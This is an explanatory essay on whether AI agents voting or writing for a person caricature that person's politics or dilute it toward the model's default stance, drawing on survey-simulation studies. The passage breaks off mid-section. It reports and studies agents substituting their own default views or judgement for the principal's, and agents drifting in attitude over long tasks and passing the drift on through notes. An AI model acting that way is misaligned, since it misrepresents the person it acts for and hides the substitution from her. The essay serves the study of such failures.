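# Whether AI agents caricature the political values of the people they act for

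## What it means for an agent to caricature its principal's politics

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, often over many steps, towards a goal somebody has set. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals now give agents some political work, such as answering a consultation, casting a vote, bargaining over a proposal or drafting an argument. To do any of this, the agent needs a working picture of what its principal believes, and that picture can be wrong in more than one way.

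A hypothetical Republican voter, Ruth, is firmly conservative on taxes and immigration and mildly conservative on guns. She also wants the government to act on climate change and bring down the cost of health care. She has little time to spend on politics, so she asks an agent to answer public consultations and vote on proposals in her name.

An agent that represents Ruth faithfully opposes a tax rise, backs stricter border enforcement, raises a modest objection to a new gun rule, and supports both an emissions limit and a cap on drug prices. A party-line agent also gets taxes and immigration right, but it turns the modest objection on guns into a fight over the Constitution, and it votes against the emissions limit and the price cap because it assumes Republicans vote that way. A drifting agent correctly supports the limit and the cap, but it finds merit in the tax rise and asks for a gentler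 border policy, because those are roughly the positions the model takes when nobody has told it whom to represent.

Both bad agents get many of Ruth's views right. The party-line agent would pass a check that covered only taxes and immigration, and the drifting agent would pass one that covered only climate and health.

Ruth is not unusual. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that mostly the politically engaged hold a consistent ideology. They compared simulated survey respondents with real ones and found that the simulated partisans followed the party line much more closely than the real partisans did.

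Agents that could run Ruth's errand are already on sale. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse by making its Dots agentic* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Forlini describes no political use, but an agent that can read a web page and send an email can answer a consultation.

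### Where the agent's picture comes from

A model acting for Ruth works from a persona, the text that specifies whom it should represent or imitate. A human assistant would get to know her over the years, but a model ordinarily keeps no lasting knowledge of her, and even an agent with a memory is reading back stored notes.

A persona can be just a label, such as an age, a sex, a race or "strong Republican". It can also be a biography, like the ones that Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had a model write for a hundred imaginary American voters, or a collection of things the person has written. Other personas come from interviews. In the Stanford class that Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes, students talked to a model about how they vote, and software saved their answers in a file that was copied word for word into the agent's instructions.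 The exception is Gudiño-Rosero (2026), who in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* further trained the models themselves on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between policy proposals.

No persona covers every issue. Ruth's may cover taxes and guns but not drug prices, and then the model has to fill the gap with what it learned in training about people who fit her description. It may do so even when the persona or the briefing papers supply an answer. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), a study of simulated deliberation with five leading models, found that partisan personas conformed to the model's stereotype of the partisan when they should have reasoned from the information they were given. The same persona failed in opposite ways depending on whether the question concerned its own party or the other one.

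A model's default stance is the position it takes when it isn't given a persona. Fulay and colleagues measured it by asking each model, with no voter profile, for a short rationale and a yes or a no. In four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, the answers on contested policies leaned liberal. A default like that would explain why the drifting agent suits Ruth on climate but not on taxes.

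In American agency law, a principal asks an agent to act for them, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps a right of control. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents do not fit this pattern, because the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds the product and the user who types the request all steer what the agent does. Here "principal" means Ruth, but their point helps explain how an agent can drift without anybody intending it, because Ruth supplies the persona and other people have shaped nearly everything else.

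### Caricature and dilution

Perkins (1975), in *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition*, was writing mainly about drawings of faces, and defined a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". This is narrower and more useful than the everyday sense, in which any unfair portrait is a caricature. A norm here is a point on a scale, such as the average length of a nose, and it is individuating when the people in the population do not all fall on the same side of it. A portrait exaggerates when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and the measurement in the portrait. If *n* is the norm, *t* the truth and *p* the portrayal, then *n* < *t* < *p* or *p* < *t* < *n*. The portrayal need not be a picture. Perkins also mentions mimics and writers of parody, and the definition extends fairly easily to opinions.

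Ruth is slightly more conservative on guns than the average American voter, who is the norm here. An agent that presents her as opposing every restriction caricatures her, because it exaggerates her conservative leaning. Presenting her as favouring a ban would be just as wrong, but it would be a plain error rather than a caricature, because it puts her on the other side of the norm.

Ruth wants action on climate, but the party-line agent votes against it. As a claim about Ruth's position on that issue, the vote is again simply wrong, but it also exaggerates what Republicans believe by turning a tendency of the group into a rule for every member. Across all five issues combined, Ruth is somewhat to the right of the average voter and the agent's version of her is much further right, so the agent still exaggerates her politics overall. Perkins allows such mixtures. The cartoonist Levine drew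 Samuel Beckett as a buzzard, exaggerating the nose and neck but shrinking the ears, and Perkins still counts the drawing as a caricature.

A charge of caricature is incomplete without a stated norm, meaning the population the person is compared with, because different traits stand out against different populations. Ruth's conservatism stands out against the whole electorate. Among Republicans, her views on climate and health costs stand out, and a caricature drawn against that background would be a Republican who talks about little else. Perkins makes the same point with Gulliver, who is huge or tiny depending on who surrounds him.

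Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) applied this definition to language models in *CoMPosT*, and required both halves of it. A complete distortion is not a caricature, and neither is an answer that merely changes with the persona, since Ruth's submission on taxes ought to read like a conservative's. They looked for text in which the persona crowds out the topic. GPT-4 stayed on the subject when it wrote about computers and electronics as "a person", but turned to questions of identity when it wrote as a nonbinary person. A reply from Ruth about bus timetables would show the same fault if it brought up the border. Political groups were among those that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature, though the evidence is simulated text, mostly forum posts and interview answers.

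Caricature can also be harder to catch than plain error. Perkins noticed that viewers who recognise the subject of a drawing tend to believe the rest of it, including features they cannot check, and he thought Nazi cartoons of Jews exploited this. If a council officer knows Ruth as a low-tax Republican and reads a submission that gets her views on taxes right, the officer has some reason to trust the page on climate as well.

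Dilution is the opposite error, in which the portrayal moves away from the principal's views and towards the model's default stance. The closest parallel in Perkins is idealisation, which makes different faces harder to tell apart by pulling them towards one standard of beauty. Dilution does the same to opinions. If an agent that dilutes acts for Ruth and then for her Democratic neighbour, its two submissions will resemble each other more than the two women's views do.

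Caricature and dilution do not always pull in opposite directions. They do on taxes, where an agent that commits both errors could land near Ruth's real view by luck. But if a moderate Democrat's agent runs on a model whose default stance is to her left, both errors push its answers leftwards. A single answer that is too far left does not show which error produced it, and telling them apart requires knowing the model's default stance.

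### Faithful to whom, and in what form

An agent could be faithful to Ruth herself, to the typical adherent, meaning the ordinary person who actually holds the outlook, or to the party's official position. Suppose the party opposes the emissions limit, the typical Republican is lukewarm about it, and Ruth supports it. An agent voting on Ruth's behalf should vote for the limit. A newspaper that wants to know how Republicans will react to the limit needs the typical adherent's view, and a party press office needs the official position.

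Gudiño-Rosero builds "digital twins", models that stand in for a citizen or a party. Researchers can check a citizen's twin against that citizen's own choices. A party's twin needs a different test because it has to combine the views of many members without losing their differences. The thesis uses Swiss parliamentary records to examine whether official party communications leave out views that the party's own lawmakers hold. Where they do, an agent that faithfully follows the official line will still misrepresent the party's members.

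Gudiño-Rosero's "bundle rule" offers a crude yardstick for the individual. It assumes that somebody on the left or the right always prefers the proposals of the candidate on that side. This makes it a party-line baseline, which predicts every choice from the label alone, and an agent that cannot beat it has shown no knowledge of Ruth beyond her party. The Brazilian models generally did beat it on proposals from Lula's and Bolsonaro's 2022 programmes. This is survey-type evidence, from volunteers choosing between pairs of proposals.

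An agent can also predict Ruth's view correctly but state it in a way she wouldn't endorse. It may correctly vote against the tax rise and then explain in her name that taxation is theft, when her objection is that the council wastes money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports the philosopher Thomas Fossen's distinction between acting for someone and portraying someone as something. An agent acts for Ruth when it casts her vote. When it writes her submission, it also portrays her as a certain kind of Republican, and that portrayal can be wrong even if the vote is right.

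Endorsement is an imperfect test because people can come to endorse what their representative puts to them. One student in the Free Systems class asked his agent how it would vote on questions he had not yet answered, and it correctly inferred a principle he had never explicitly stated, a preference for transparency over restriction. That looks like good representation, but the class's teachers also write that at times they seemed to be letting the model think for them. If Ruth signs everything her agent drafts for a year, her signature will be weaker evidence at the end of the year than at the start.

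### Mirroring and judgement

All this assumes that the agent should reproduce what Ruth thinks. Theorists of representation have long disagreed about whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows the expressed preferences of the people they represent, or a trustee, who follows their own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of November 1774. His colleague had told the voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke replied that their wishes deserved great weight, but that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and he rejected binding instructions. He argued that it made no sense to settle a question before discussing it, or to leave the decision to people three hundred miles from the arguments.

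That argument has some force for agents. A proposal can change between Ruth's briefing and the vote, and the agent may see the amendment when Ruth does not. But Burke's electors knew whose judgement they were getting, whereas Ruth did not choose the model's default stance and probably does not know what it is. Cheong and colleagues add that constraints on human agents, such as liability and reputation, do not work on AI agents. When Fulay and colleagues had models vote as trustees, considering voters' long-term interests, the votes on contested questions moved towards the default stance.

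The political theorist Hanna Pitkin held that both sides of the old dispute were right, because a representative must really act, but in a way that the person represented does not object to. Andrew Rehfeld, also quoted in the Stanford entry, thinks the dispute combines three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how much the threat of sanctions influences the representative. Separating them seems right for Ruth, who might want to rely on the agent's judgement about whether a price cap would work, but on her own about whether cheaper medicine is worth the drawbacks.

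A vote against Ruth's stated view is therefore not always dilution. If she asked the agent to use its judgement, and it acted on a fact she would accept, it did its job. But the same vote could also come from drift, and the vote alone doesn't show which happened. So mirroring is the safer standard unless the principal has asked for something else, if only because she can check whether the agent met it.

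### From survey answers to long tasks

Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from models imitating partisans rather than acting for a principal. The largest part of this evidence is survey answers, as in the work of Bang and colleagues. There is less evidence on political writing. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate real users of X during the 2024 American election and found that they exaggerated both sides, but right-leaning users more. There is even less evidence on agents voting on behalf of an actual person, and the Free Systems class, which also let its agents bargain, had thirty students.

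These kinds of evidence cannot replace one another. A pollster can use a simulated public that gets the percentages right even if it gets Ruth wrong, but Ruth needs an agent that gets her own views right. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an agent dealing with outsiders must also hold its principal's stated positions under flattery or pressure, and that developers largely leave this role out when they train and measure agents.

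There is almost no evidence on long tasks. In an interview for *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who runs Free Systems, described giving agents grinding, repetitive work. The agents' stated attitudes shifted towards hostility to American capitalism, and the shift passed to later agents through notes the earlier ones left. Hall's group had not yet tested whether it also changed the agents' work, such as the slant of a daily news summary.

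## Simulated voters follow the party line more closely than real ones

Most of the survey evidence comes from experiments that simulate people who have already answered a survey. Researchers describe one respondent in a prompt, for example as a 52-year-old white woman with a college degree who calls herself a Republican and a conservative, and tell a model to answer the survey's questions as she would. They repeat this for several hundred respondents and compare the simulated answers with the real ones. The model has only a handful of facts about a stranger, but an agent is in much the same position when it reaches a question that its principal's persona does not cover.

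Early results were encouraging. In work published in 2023, researchers gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, short backstories of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Each backstory included the person's race, gender, age, party, ideology, church attendance and a few other details. GPT-3 put the average chance of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 at 39.1%, and 40.4% of the real respondents had voted for him. Its estimate for Donald Trump was about five points too low in 2016 and six points too high in 2020. The correlations between answers were also much like those among real respondents. This test was easier than it sounds, though, because the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real answers and had it supply only the twelfth, so every correlation paired a simulated answer with a real one.

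Political scientists then tried ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo on "feeling thermometers", which ask how warmly a person feels towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. They simulated 7,530 survey respondents thirty times each. The simulated average for every group was within one standard deviation of the real average, which is a loose standard, and the groups ranked in roughly the right order. But when the researchers separated the results by party, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. Simulated Republicans were similarly extreme, and the errors reached 10 or 20 points. These errors were not visible in the overall averages because the two parties' exaggerations were in opposite directions.

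The same data measured affective polarization, which is warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other. Among real partisans it was 7.8 points higher in 2016 and 2020 than in 2012, and among simulated ones it was 12.5 points higher. Simulated partisans also differed from one another about half as much as real ones did.

These models are long out of date. Even in 2023, the same prompt produced milder answers in July than it had in April, before OpenAI updated the model. Any figure for exaggeration applies only to the model version tested, so the recent measurements matter most.

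### Four measurements of a simulated public

Bang and colleagues made the most thorough recent measurements, using three American surveys. In one, 622 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, a national survey from which they used 12 questions and 856 respondents. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. They tested two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered only the Mechanical Turk survey. Each persona consisted only of a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

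Cross-issue correlation measures how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on an unrelated one. Bang and colleagues computed the correlation for every pair of questions from different policy areas, such as climate and veterans' care, and averaged the absolute values, because the sign depends on how the questions are worded. The party gap is the difference between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's. The spread within each party is the standard deviation of its members' answers. The variance explained by party is the share of the total variation in answers that is due to differences between the parties' average answers.

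The share of variance that party explains depends on both the gap between the parties and the spread within them, so moderate distortions of the two can together make party a much stronger predictor of people's answers. Suppose the two parties are equally large, their averages lie *g* points apart, and answers within each party have a standard deviation of *s*. Party then explains a share *g*² / (*g*² + 4*s*²) of the variance. With a gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 10%. If a model multiplies the gap by 2.23 and the standard deviation by 0.41, the share rises to about 77%. The starting gap and standard deviation are invented, but the multipliers are the ones Bang and colleagues found for GPT-6.1-Sol.

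The table gives each result as a ratio to the human value, so 1 means a perfect match. The final column compares one group of real respondents with another to show how much a faithful simulation's ratio could differ from 1 because of sampling error alone.

| Measure | Qwen, three surveys | Gemma, three surveys | GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-issue correlation | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
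| Party gap | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread within each party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Variance explained by party | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

On every survey, every model overstated the correlations between questions in different policy areas, such as climate and veterans' care, by far more than sampling error could explain. Correlations within a policy area, where answers should be related, were also too high, but less so, at 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level.

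GPT-6.1-Sol was the newest and strongest of the three models, and it was the most extreme on all four measures. On the same survey, Qwen's cross-issue correlation was 1.73 times the human figure and Gemma's was 2.80 times. These results give no sign that the problem goes away on its own as models improve, but they are weak evidence that stronger models caricature more. The two open models answered each question separately, whereas GPT-6.1-Sol filled in all fourteen answers in a single call, with its earlier answers in view, which may have made them more consistent. Qwen's answers also varied more at random from one draw to the next, which weakens any correlation and partly explains its milder figures.

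*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar result for four other models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Meta's Llama family. In the General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles. Among the simulated respondents, they explained 60 to 69%. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5% and the highest simulated figure was about 67%. Such large gaps were not typical, and they came on questions that touch on politics or identity. Across all pairings of a question with a demographic trait, the simulated figure exceeded the real one by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points. The bigger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

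The exaggeration may also be uneven between the parties. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how much weight people put on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models came closer to real liberals when told to answer as a liberal, but matched real conservatives less well when told to answer as a conservative. Adding a persona with demographic details pushed the answers further from the human data, and on authority and purity they resembled no human group in the comparison. The human answers came from volunteers in a study published in 2009, so some of the mismatch could reflect changes among conservatives since then. Still, the result is discouraging for someone like Ruth if she hopes a fuller description will be enough to fix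 her agent.

Models seem to make simulated people too consistent even when they aren't given a party label. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports tests of 37 models on questionnaires about work performance and engagement. The median model's answers had about half the spread of human answers, and answers to different questions correlated too strongly.

### The same averages from two different publics

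A simulated public can get every overall percentage right and still follow the party line more closely than real voters do. The table shows the views of six invented voters, including Ruth, on an emissions limit and a tax rise. The last two columns show how a model that knew only their parties might answer for them.

| Voter | Party | Limit, real | Tax rise, real | Limit, simulated | Tax rise, simulated |
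|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Democrat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | Democrat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carla | Democrat | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ruth | Republican | yes | no | no | no |
| Sam | Republican | no | no | no | no |
| Tom | Republican | no | no | no | no |

In both the real and simulated publics, three of the six voters support the emissions limit and three support the tax rise. The totals match even though the simulation swapped Ruth's vote on the limit with Carla's, because the two errors cancel. The swap raises the correlation between the two issues from 0.33 among the real voters to 1 among the simulated ones, which is three times as high and within the range that Bang and colleagues found. Party explains 11% of the variance in the real votes on the limit and all of the variance in the simulated votes.

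When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to the Mechanical Turk survey to match the overall human percentages on each question, the correlation between answers on different issues was still 1.54 times the human level with Qwen and 2.43 times with Gemma. Chen and colleagues found that models came very close to the overall distribution of American answers when asked for it directly. But when the researchers used the simulated publics to identify the demographic group most in favour of something, as a campaign or marketing team might, the result was wrong in half of the American cases.

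### Why real voters are less consistent

The standard account of how real voters' opinions fit together comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964). Converse called this fit "constraint" and measured it by how well one attitude predicts another. He compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate. On a scale where 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other, the average association between domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. The average association between issue positions and party was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

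Using interviews from 1956, Converse classed 2.5% of the electorate as ideologues, people who judged parties and policies by some abstract standard such as left and right. Another 9% used such ideas but did not seem to rely on them much, or perhaps did not fully grasp them. The largest share, 42%, judged the parties by what they would do for farmers, workers, business or some other group. The rest talked about whether times were good or bad, a single policy, or nothing to do with policy.

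One man in the interviews called himself a strong Socialist because he was a working man and Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. Yet he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to think. He had not learned, as people who follow politics closely do, that being a Socialist usually goes with supporting public ownership. An agent voting on his behalf based on his Socialist label would have chosen to nationalise the power company.

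The share of Americans who reason in ideological terms has grown considerably since the 1950s, so Converse's percentages don't describe today's electorate. The comparisons by Bang and colleagues don't depend on those percentages, because their human respondents are recent. In these comparisons, the simulated public behaves like a population of what Converse called ideologues. A model given the label "Republican" answers more as a candidate for Congress might than as most Republicans would.

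Voters with consistent views are not necessarily wiser, so an agent that made Ruth's views more consistent would not necessarily be helping her. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) note that a large literature has confirmed Converse's findings, and that scholars have worried about what they mean for democracy. They argue that whether this worry is justified depends on how people come to hold consistent views. If people get there by reasoning from principles, inconsistency may be a defect. If they get there under pressure to conform, Ruth's mixture of views may only show that she has felt less of that pressure.

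Simulated voters might look too consistent merely because they make fewer random mistakes than real people, who sometimes misread questions or tick the wrong box. Such mistakes weaken the correlations in human data. The standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question. Most respondents to the Mechanical Turk survey answered again ten days later, and that correlation was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how strongly they identified with a party. Correcting for mistakes would therefore raise the human cross-issue correlations by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. That accounts for much of Qwen's excess on this survey, though Qwen's own answers are noisy too and would also need correcting. It leaves most of Gemma's excess, and nearly all of GPT-6.1-Sol's, unexplained.

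The same retest suggests that departures from the party line are real opinions. If people with weak or no party ties were answering at random, their answers should have changed more over the ten days than those of strong partisans. Instead, independents' answers changed the least, and weak partisans' answers changed about as much as strong partisans' did.

### What follows for one ordinary partisan's agent

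If Ruth's persona doesn't mention an issue, such as drug prices, the survey evidence suggests that an agent will guess her view from her party and greatly overestimate how closely the two are linked. Telling the agent about her other unusual views may not help much. Bang and colleagues told Qwen how a persona departed from its party in three policy areas, but Qwen's answers in the remaining two were as closely tied to the rest as before.

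Guessing a person's view from their party can be reasonable. Suppose 60% of Republicans oppose a cap on drug prices. An agent that votes against the cap for every Republican will be right about 60% of them. An agent that matches the real split by voting against the cap for a random 60% of Republicans will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a simulated public can misrepresent Republicans as a group even when each answer is a defensible guess about the person, and making the answers more varied would not necessarily serve any individual Republican better.

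However, the guesses are repeatedly wrong about the same people, including Ruth. There is also little sign that the models have knowledge that would make up for a thin persona. Chen and colleagues compared the models' predictions about individual Americans with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics, including party and political views. The table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best AI model only tied with it. A basic statistical model fitted to the same facts reached 62.2%. This comparison is close to testing an agent against the party-line baseline, and the AI models did not pass.

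This evidence is about simulated partisans, and a cross-issue correlation 4.65 times too high does not measure how often an agent would cast the wrong vote. A Republican who agrees with the party on nearly everything could use the same agent for years without finding a mistake, while Ruth might find one on the first day.

Answering a survey also differs from acting for someone. An agent that votes or replies to a consultation for Ruth can read the text of a particular proposal, and perhaps her old letters about the price of her prescriptions. It could also ask her, or leave the question blank. The simulated respondents could do neither, because Bang and colleagues' instructions to the open models ended by requiring a single number.

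## How a label turns into an exaggerated partisan

Bang and colleagues used personas that gave a person's party and ideology but none of their views on climate, banks or veterans' care, so the model had to supply those views.

Researchers have two main explanations for why models supply views that are too partisan. The first, filling in, is that the model treats the differences between Democrats and Republicans as a description of the typical Democrat. The second, salience, is that a political statement in the persona influences the model's answers more than the same fact influences the person. The explanations suggest opposite remedies. Ruth should tell her agent more about her politics if it gets her wrong by filling in, but she may do better to tell it less if the cause is salience. The evidence comes from models that describe the parties or imitate partisans in questionnaires, chats and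 a mock social network, and none of it comes from agents working for a principal.

### Why the rarer answer comes to stand for the group

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a mental shortcut, the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how common a trait is in a group by how strongly it distinguishes that group from others. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, express this distinctiveness as a ratio:

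P(trait | group) / P(trait | other group)

The ratio's numerator is the share of the group that has the trait, and its denominator is the share of the comparison group that has it. Their example is the belief that Floridians are elderly. People over 65 are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, which gives old age a high ratio, but only about 17% of Floridians are that old.

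The same thing can happen to political opinions. In the table, invented voters respond to a proposal to loosen gun laws. The last column models the heuristic in one simple way, by multiplying each Republican share by its ratio and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Ratio | Republicans, as distorted by the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 20% | 2% | 10 | 66% |
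| Somewhat support | 40% | 20% | 2 | 26% |
| Somewhat oppose | 25% | 38% | 0.66 | 5% |
| Strongly oppose | 15% | 40% | 0.38 | 2% |

Ruth's answer, "somewhat support", is the most common among Republicans. But "strongly support" has a ratio of 10, compared with 2 for "somewhat support", so multiplying by the ratio raises its share from one Republican in five to two in three. A milder version, which multiplies by the square root of the ratio, still raises "strongly support" to 42% and makes it the most common answer. An agent that pictured Republicans this way would exaggerate Ruth's modest view on guns.

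The stereotype is partly true, since Republicans in the table are keener on the proposal than Democrats. It also depends on the comparison group, which corresponds to the norm in Perkins's definition of caricature. Bordalo and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison group by showing people a group of ordinary objects next to a second group. When they changed only the second group, people's estimates of the first shifted towards whatever now set it apart from the second.

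### Do models use the same shortcut?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, put ten questions from the American National Election Studies to six older models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They gave the models no persona and asked them to place the Republican or the Democratic Party on a scale, usually from 1 to 7. They then compared the answers with where party supporters had placed themselves and where human respondents had placed the parties.

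On the health insurance question, 1 meant that a government plan should cover all costs and 7 meant that people should rely on private insurance. Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. Human respondents guessed 5.1 and 2.9, slightly overstating the gap. GPT-3.5 guessed 6.9 and 2.3.

Jeoung and colleagues measured the exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma), defined by

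guess about Republicans = true Republican average + γ × (true Republican average − true Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means an accurate guess, and a γ of 1 means that the guess overshoots by the whole distance between the parties. Averaged over the ten questions, γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. These averages are unreliable because γ becomes very large where the parties hardly differ. On women's role in society, for example, the parties' real averages were 2.8 and 2.6, and people's γ was 3.26. The medians are more reliable, at about 0.12 for people, 0.73 for GPT-4 and 1.35 for GPT-3.5. Both models compare worse with people on the medians than on the averages.

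We can test whether a model relies on the heuristic by comparing questions where a party's most distinctive answer is also its most common with questions where it isn't. A wide party gap alone does not show that the model relies on it. On the liberal–conservative scale, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer among Republicans. On defence spending, their most common answer was 4, but their most distinctive was still 6. GPT-3.5 overshot the Republican average by 0.9 points on the liberal–conservative scale and by 2.0 on defence. GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 also erred further towards the distinctive answer on defence. These larger errors on defence are what we would expect if the models relied on the heuristic, though two questions are limited evidence.

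The comparison is imperfect, however, because the supporters placed themselves while the models placed the party, and a party's leaders and platform may well be more extreme than its voters. The human guesses are a closer comparison, since those respondents also placed the party, and they exaggerated much less than the models did. But the survey answers were spread over decades, and a model asked about "the Republican Party" may answer based on today's party.

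Jeoung and colleagues also tried three prompts to reduce the exaggeration. One warned the model about the heuristic, another asked it to give reasons, and the third repeated the warning, showed the model its first answer, and asked it to revise. They scored each prompt by finding the answer that most distinguished the model's Republicans from its Democrats, computing that answer's ratio, and dividing by the share of real Republicans who gave it. On the election-survey questions, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, while the human data scored 18. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 both started at 11. Qwen2.5's score hardly changed, and Llama 3's got worse with two of the three prompts.

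GPT-4's improvement may come partly from how the researchers calculated the ratios. They added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. A model that always gives a certain answer for Republicans and never gives it for Democrats then has a ratio of 21 if they ask it twenty times, but only 6 if they ask it five times. On four of the ten questions, both the warning and the request for reasons cut GPT-4's score by a factor of almost exactly 3.5, which is 21 divided by 6. So GPT-4 may have kept giving the same answers but been asked fewer times.

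### People misjudge the parties too

Models learn from what people write, and people have a badly distorted picture of the parties. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to certain groups. On average, they thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were, and 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. People were wrong about their own party too, with Republicans putting their party's share of high earners at 33%.

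The heuristic seems to explain the mistakes, since high earners are rare in both parties but more common among Republicans. Heterodox Academy's *Gut Check* describes later experiments that tested this directly. Researchers told some participants what share of Americans earning over $250,000 are Republicans, which indicates how distinctive high incomes are of the party. Those participants then gave more stereotyped estimates of how many Republicans earn that much. Time pressure also increased stereotyping, while a 15-second wait before answering reduced it.

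For seven of the eight groups that Ahler and Sood asked about, the people who followed politics most closely had the most distorted beliefs. Those people presumably write more about politics, so the text that models learn from may be more stereotyped than the average person's beliefs. That would explain why the models in Jeoung's study exaggerated more than the human respondents, but none of these researchers traced a model's error back to its training text.

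Further training may add to the distortion. Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 with the version from before it was trained on human feedback. The two gave the same answer 40% of the time. Where they differed, the chat version mostly exaggerated Republicans more and Democrats less.

Models are not always worse than people at predicting partisans' answers. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 partisans six questions about green consumption and had them guess how the other side would answer. They asked GPT-4o the same questions, telling it only to answer as a typical Republican or Democrat. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.7, compared with 3.1 for GPT-4o answering as a Republican. Real Democrats averaged 4.1, compared with 4.6 for GPT-4o answering as a Democrat.

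The model caricatured both parties, but Democrats' guesses about Republicans were even less accurate, off by 1.49 standard deviations compared with the model's 0.61. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were more accurate than the model's, off by 0.24 compared with 0.56. So a Democratic council officer might misjudge Ruth's views on the environment more than her agent would.

### Describing a group is easier than imitating its members

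A model can estimate roughly how opinion in a group divides and still imitate its members badly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested five models on groups such as Democrats and Republicans. In one version of the task, the model estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. In another, it wrote thirty answers as if sampling from the group. The researchers measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

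GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it described the groups and 0.278 when it produced the thirty answers, which is 21% higher. The increase ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. When the researchers used the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to each possible answer before giving one, the error rose to 0.550, compared with 0.363 for assuming that every answer was equally popular. Using these probabilities is the closest method to what an agent does when it casts a single vote, and the models put nearly all the probability on one or two answers.

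This adds a source of error that the heuristic does not cover. In the gun example, a model with the true percentages that always gave the most common answer would answer "somewhat support" for every Republican. Its Republicans would be too alike, but none would be more extreme than Ruth. A model that followed the heuristic would answer "strongly support" for most of them. The two errors are indistinguishable on a yes-or-no question, because both turn a 60% majority into 100%.

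Part of the problem still seems to be missing knowledge. When Meister and colleagues showed the models how the group had answered five similar questions, every model except GPT-3.5 improved. For example, when models were given only the label, simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. With the examples, the gap shrank considerably. This is what we would expect if models exaggerate because they rely on stereotypes when they lack facts about a group.

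### When the persona says too much

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, found a case where removing true facts about people made their simulated versions more accurate. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, giving each person's demographics, ideology, hobbies and the national problems they considered most important, along with three kinds of explicitly partisan statement.

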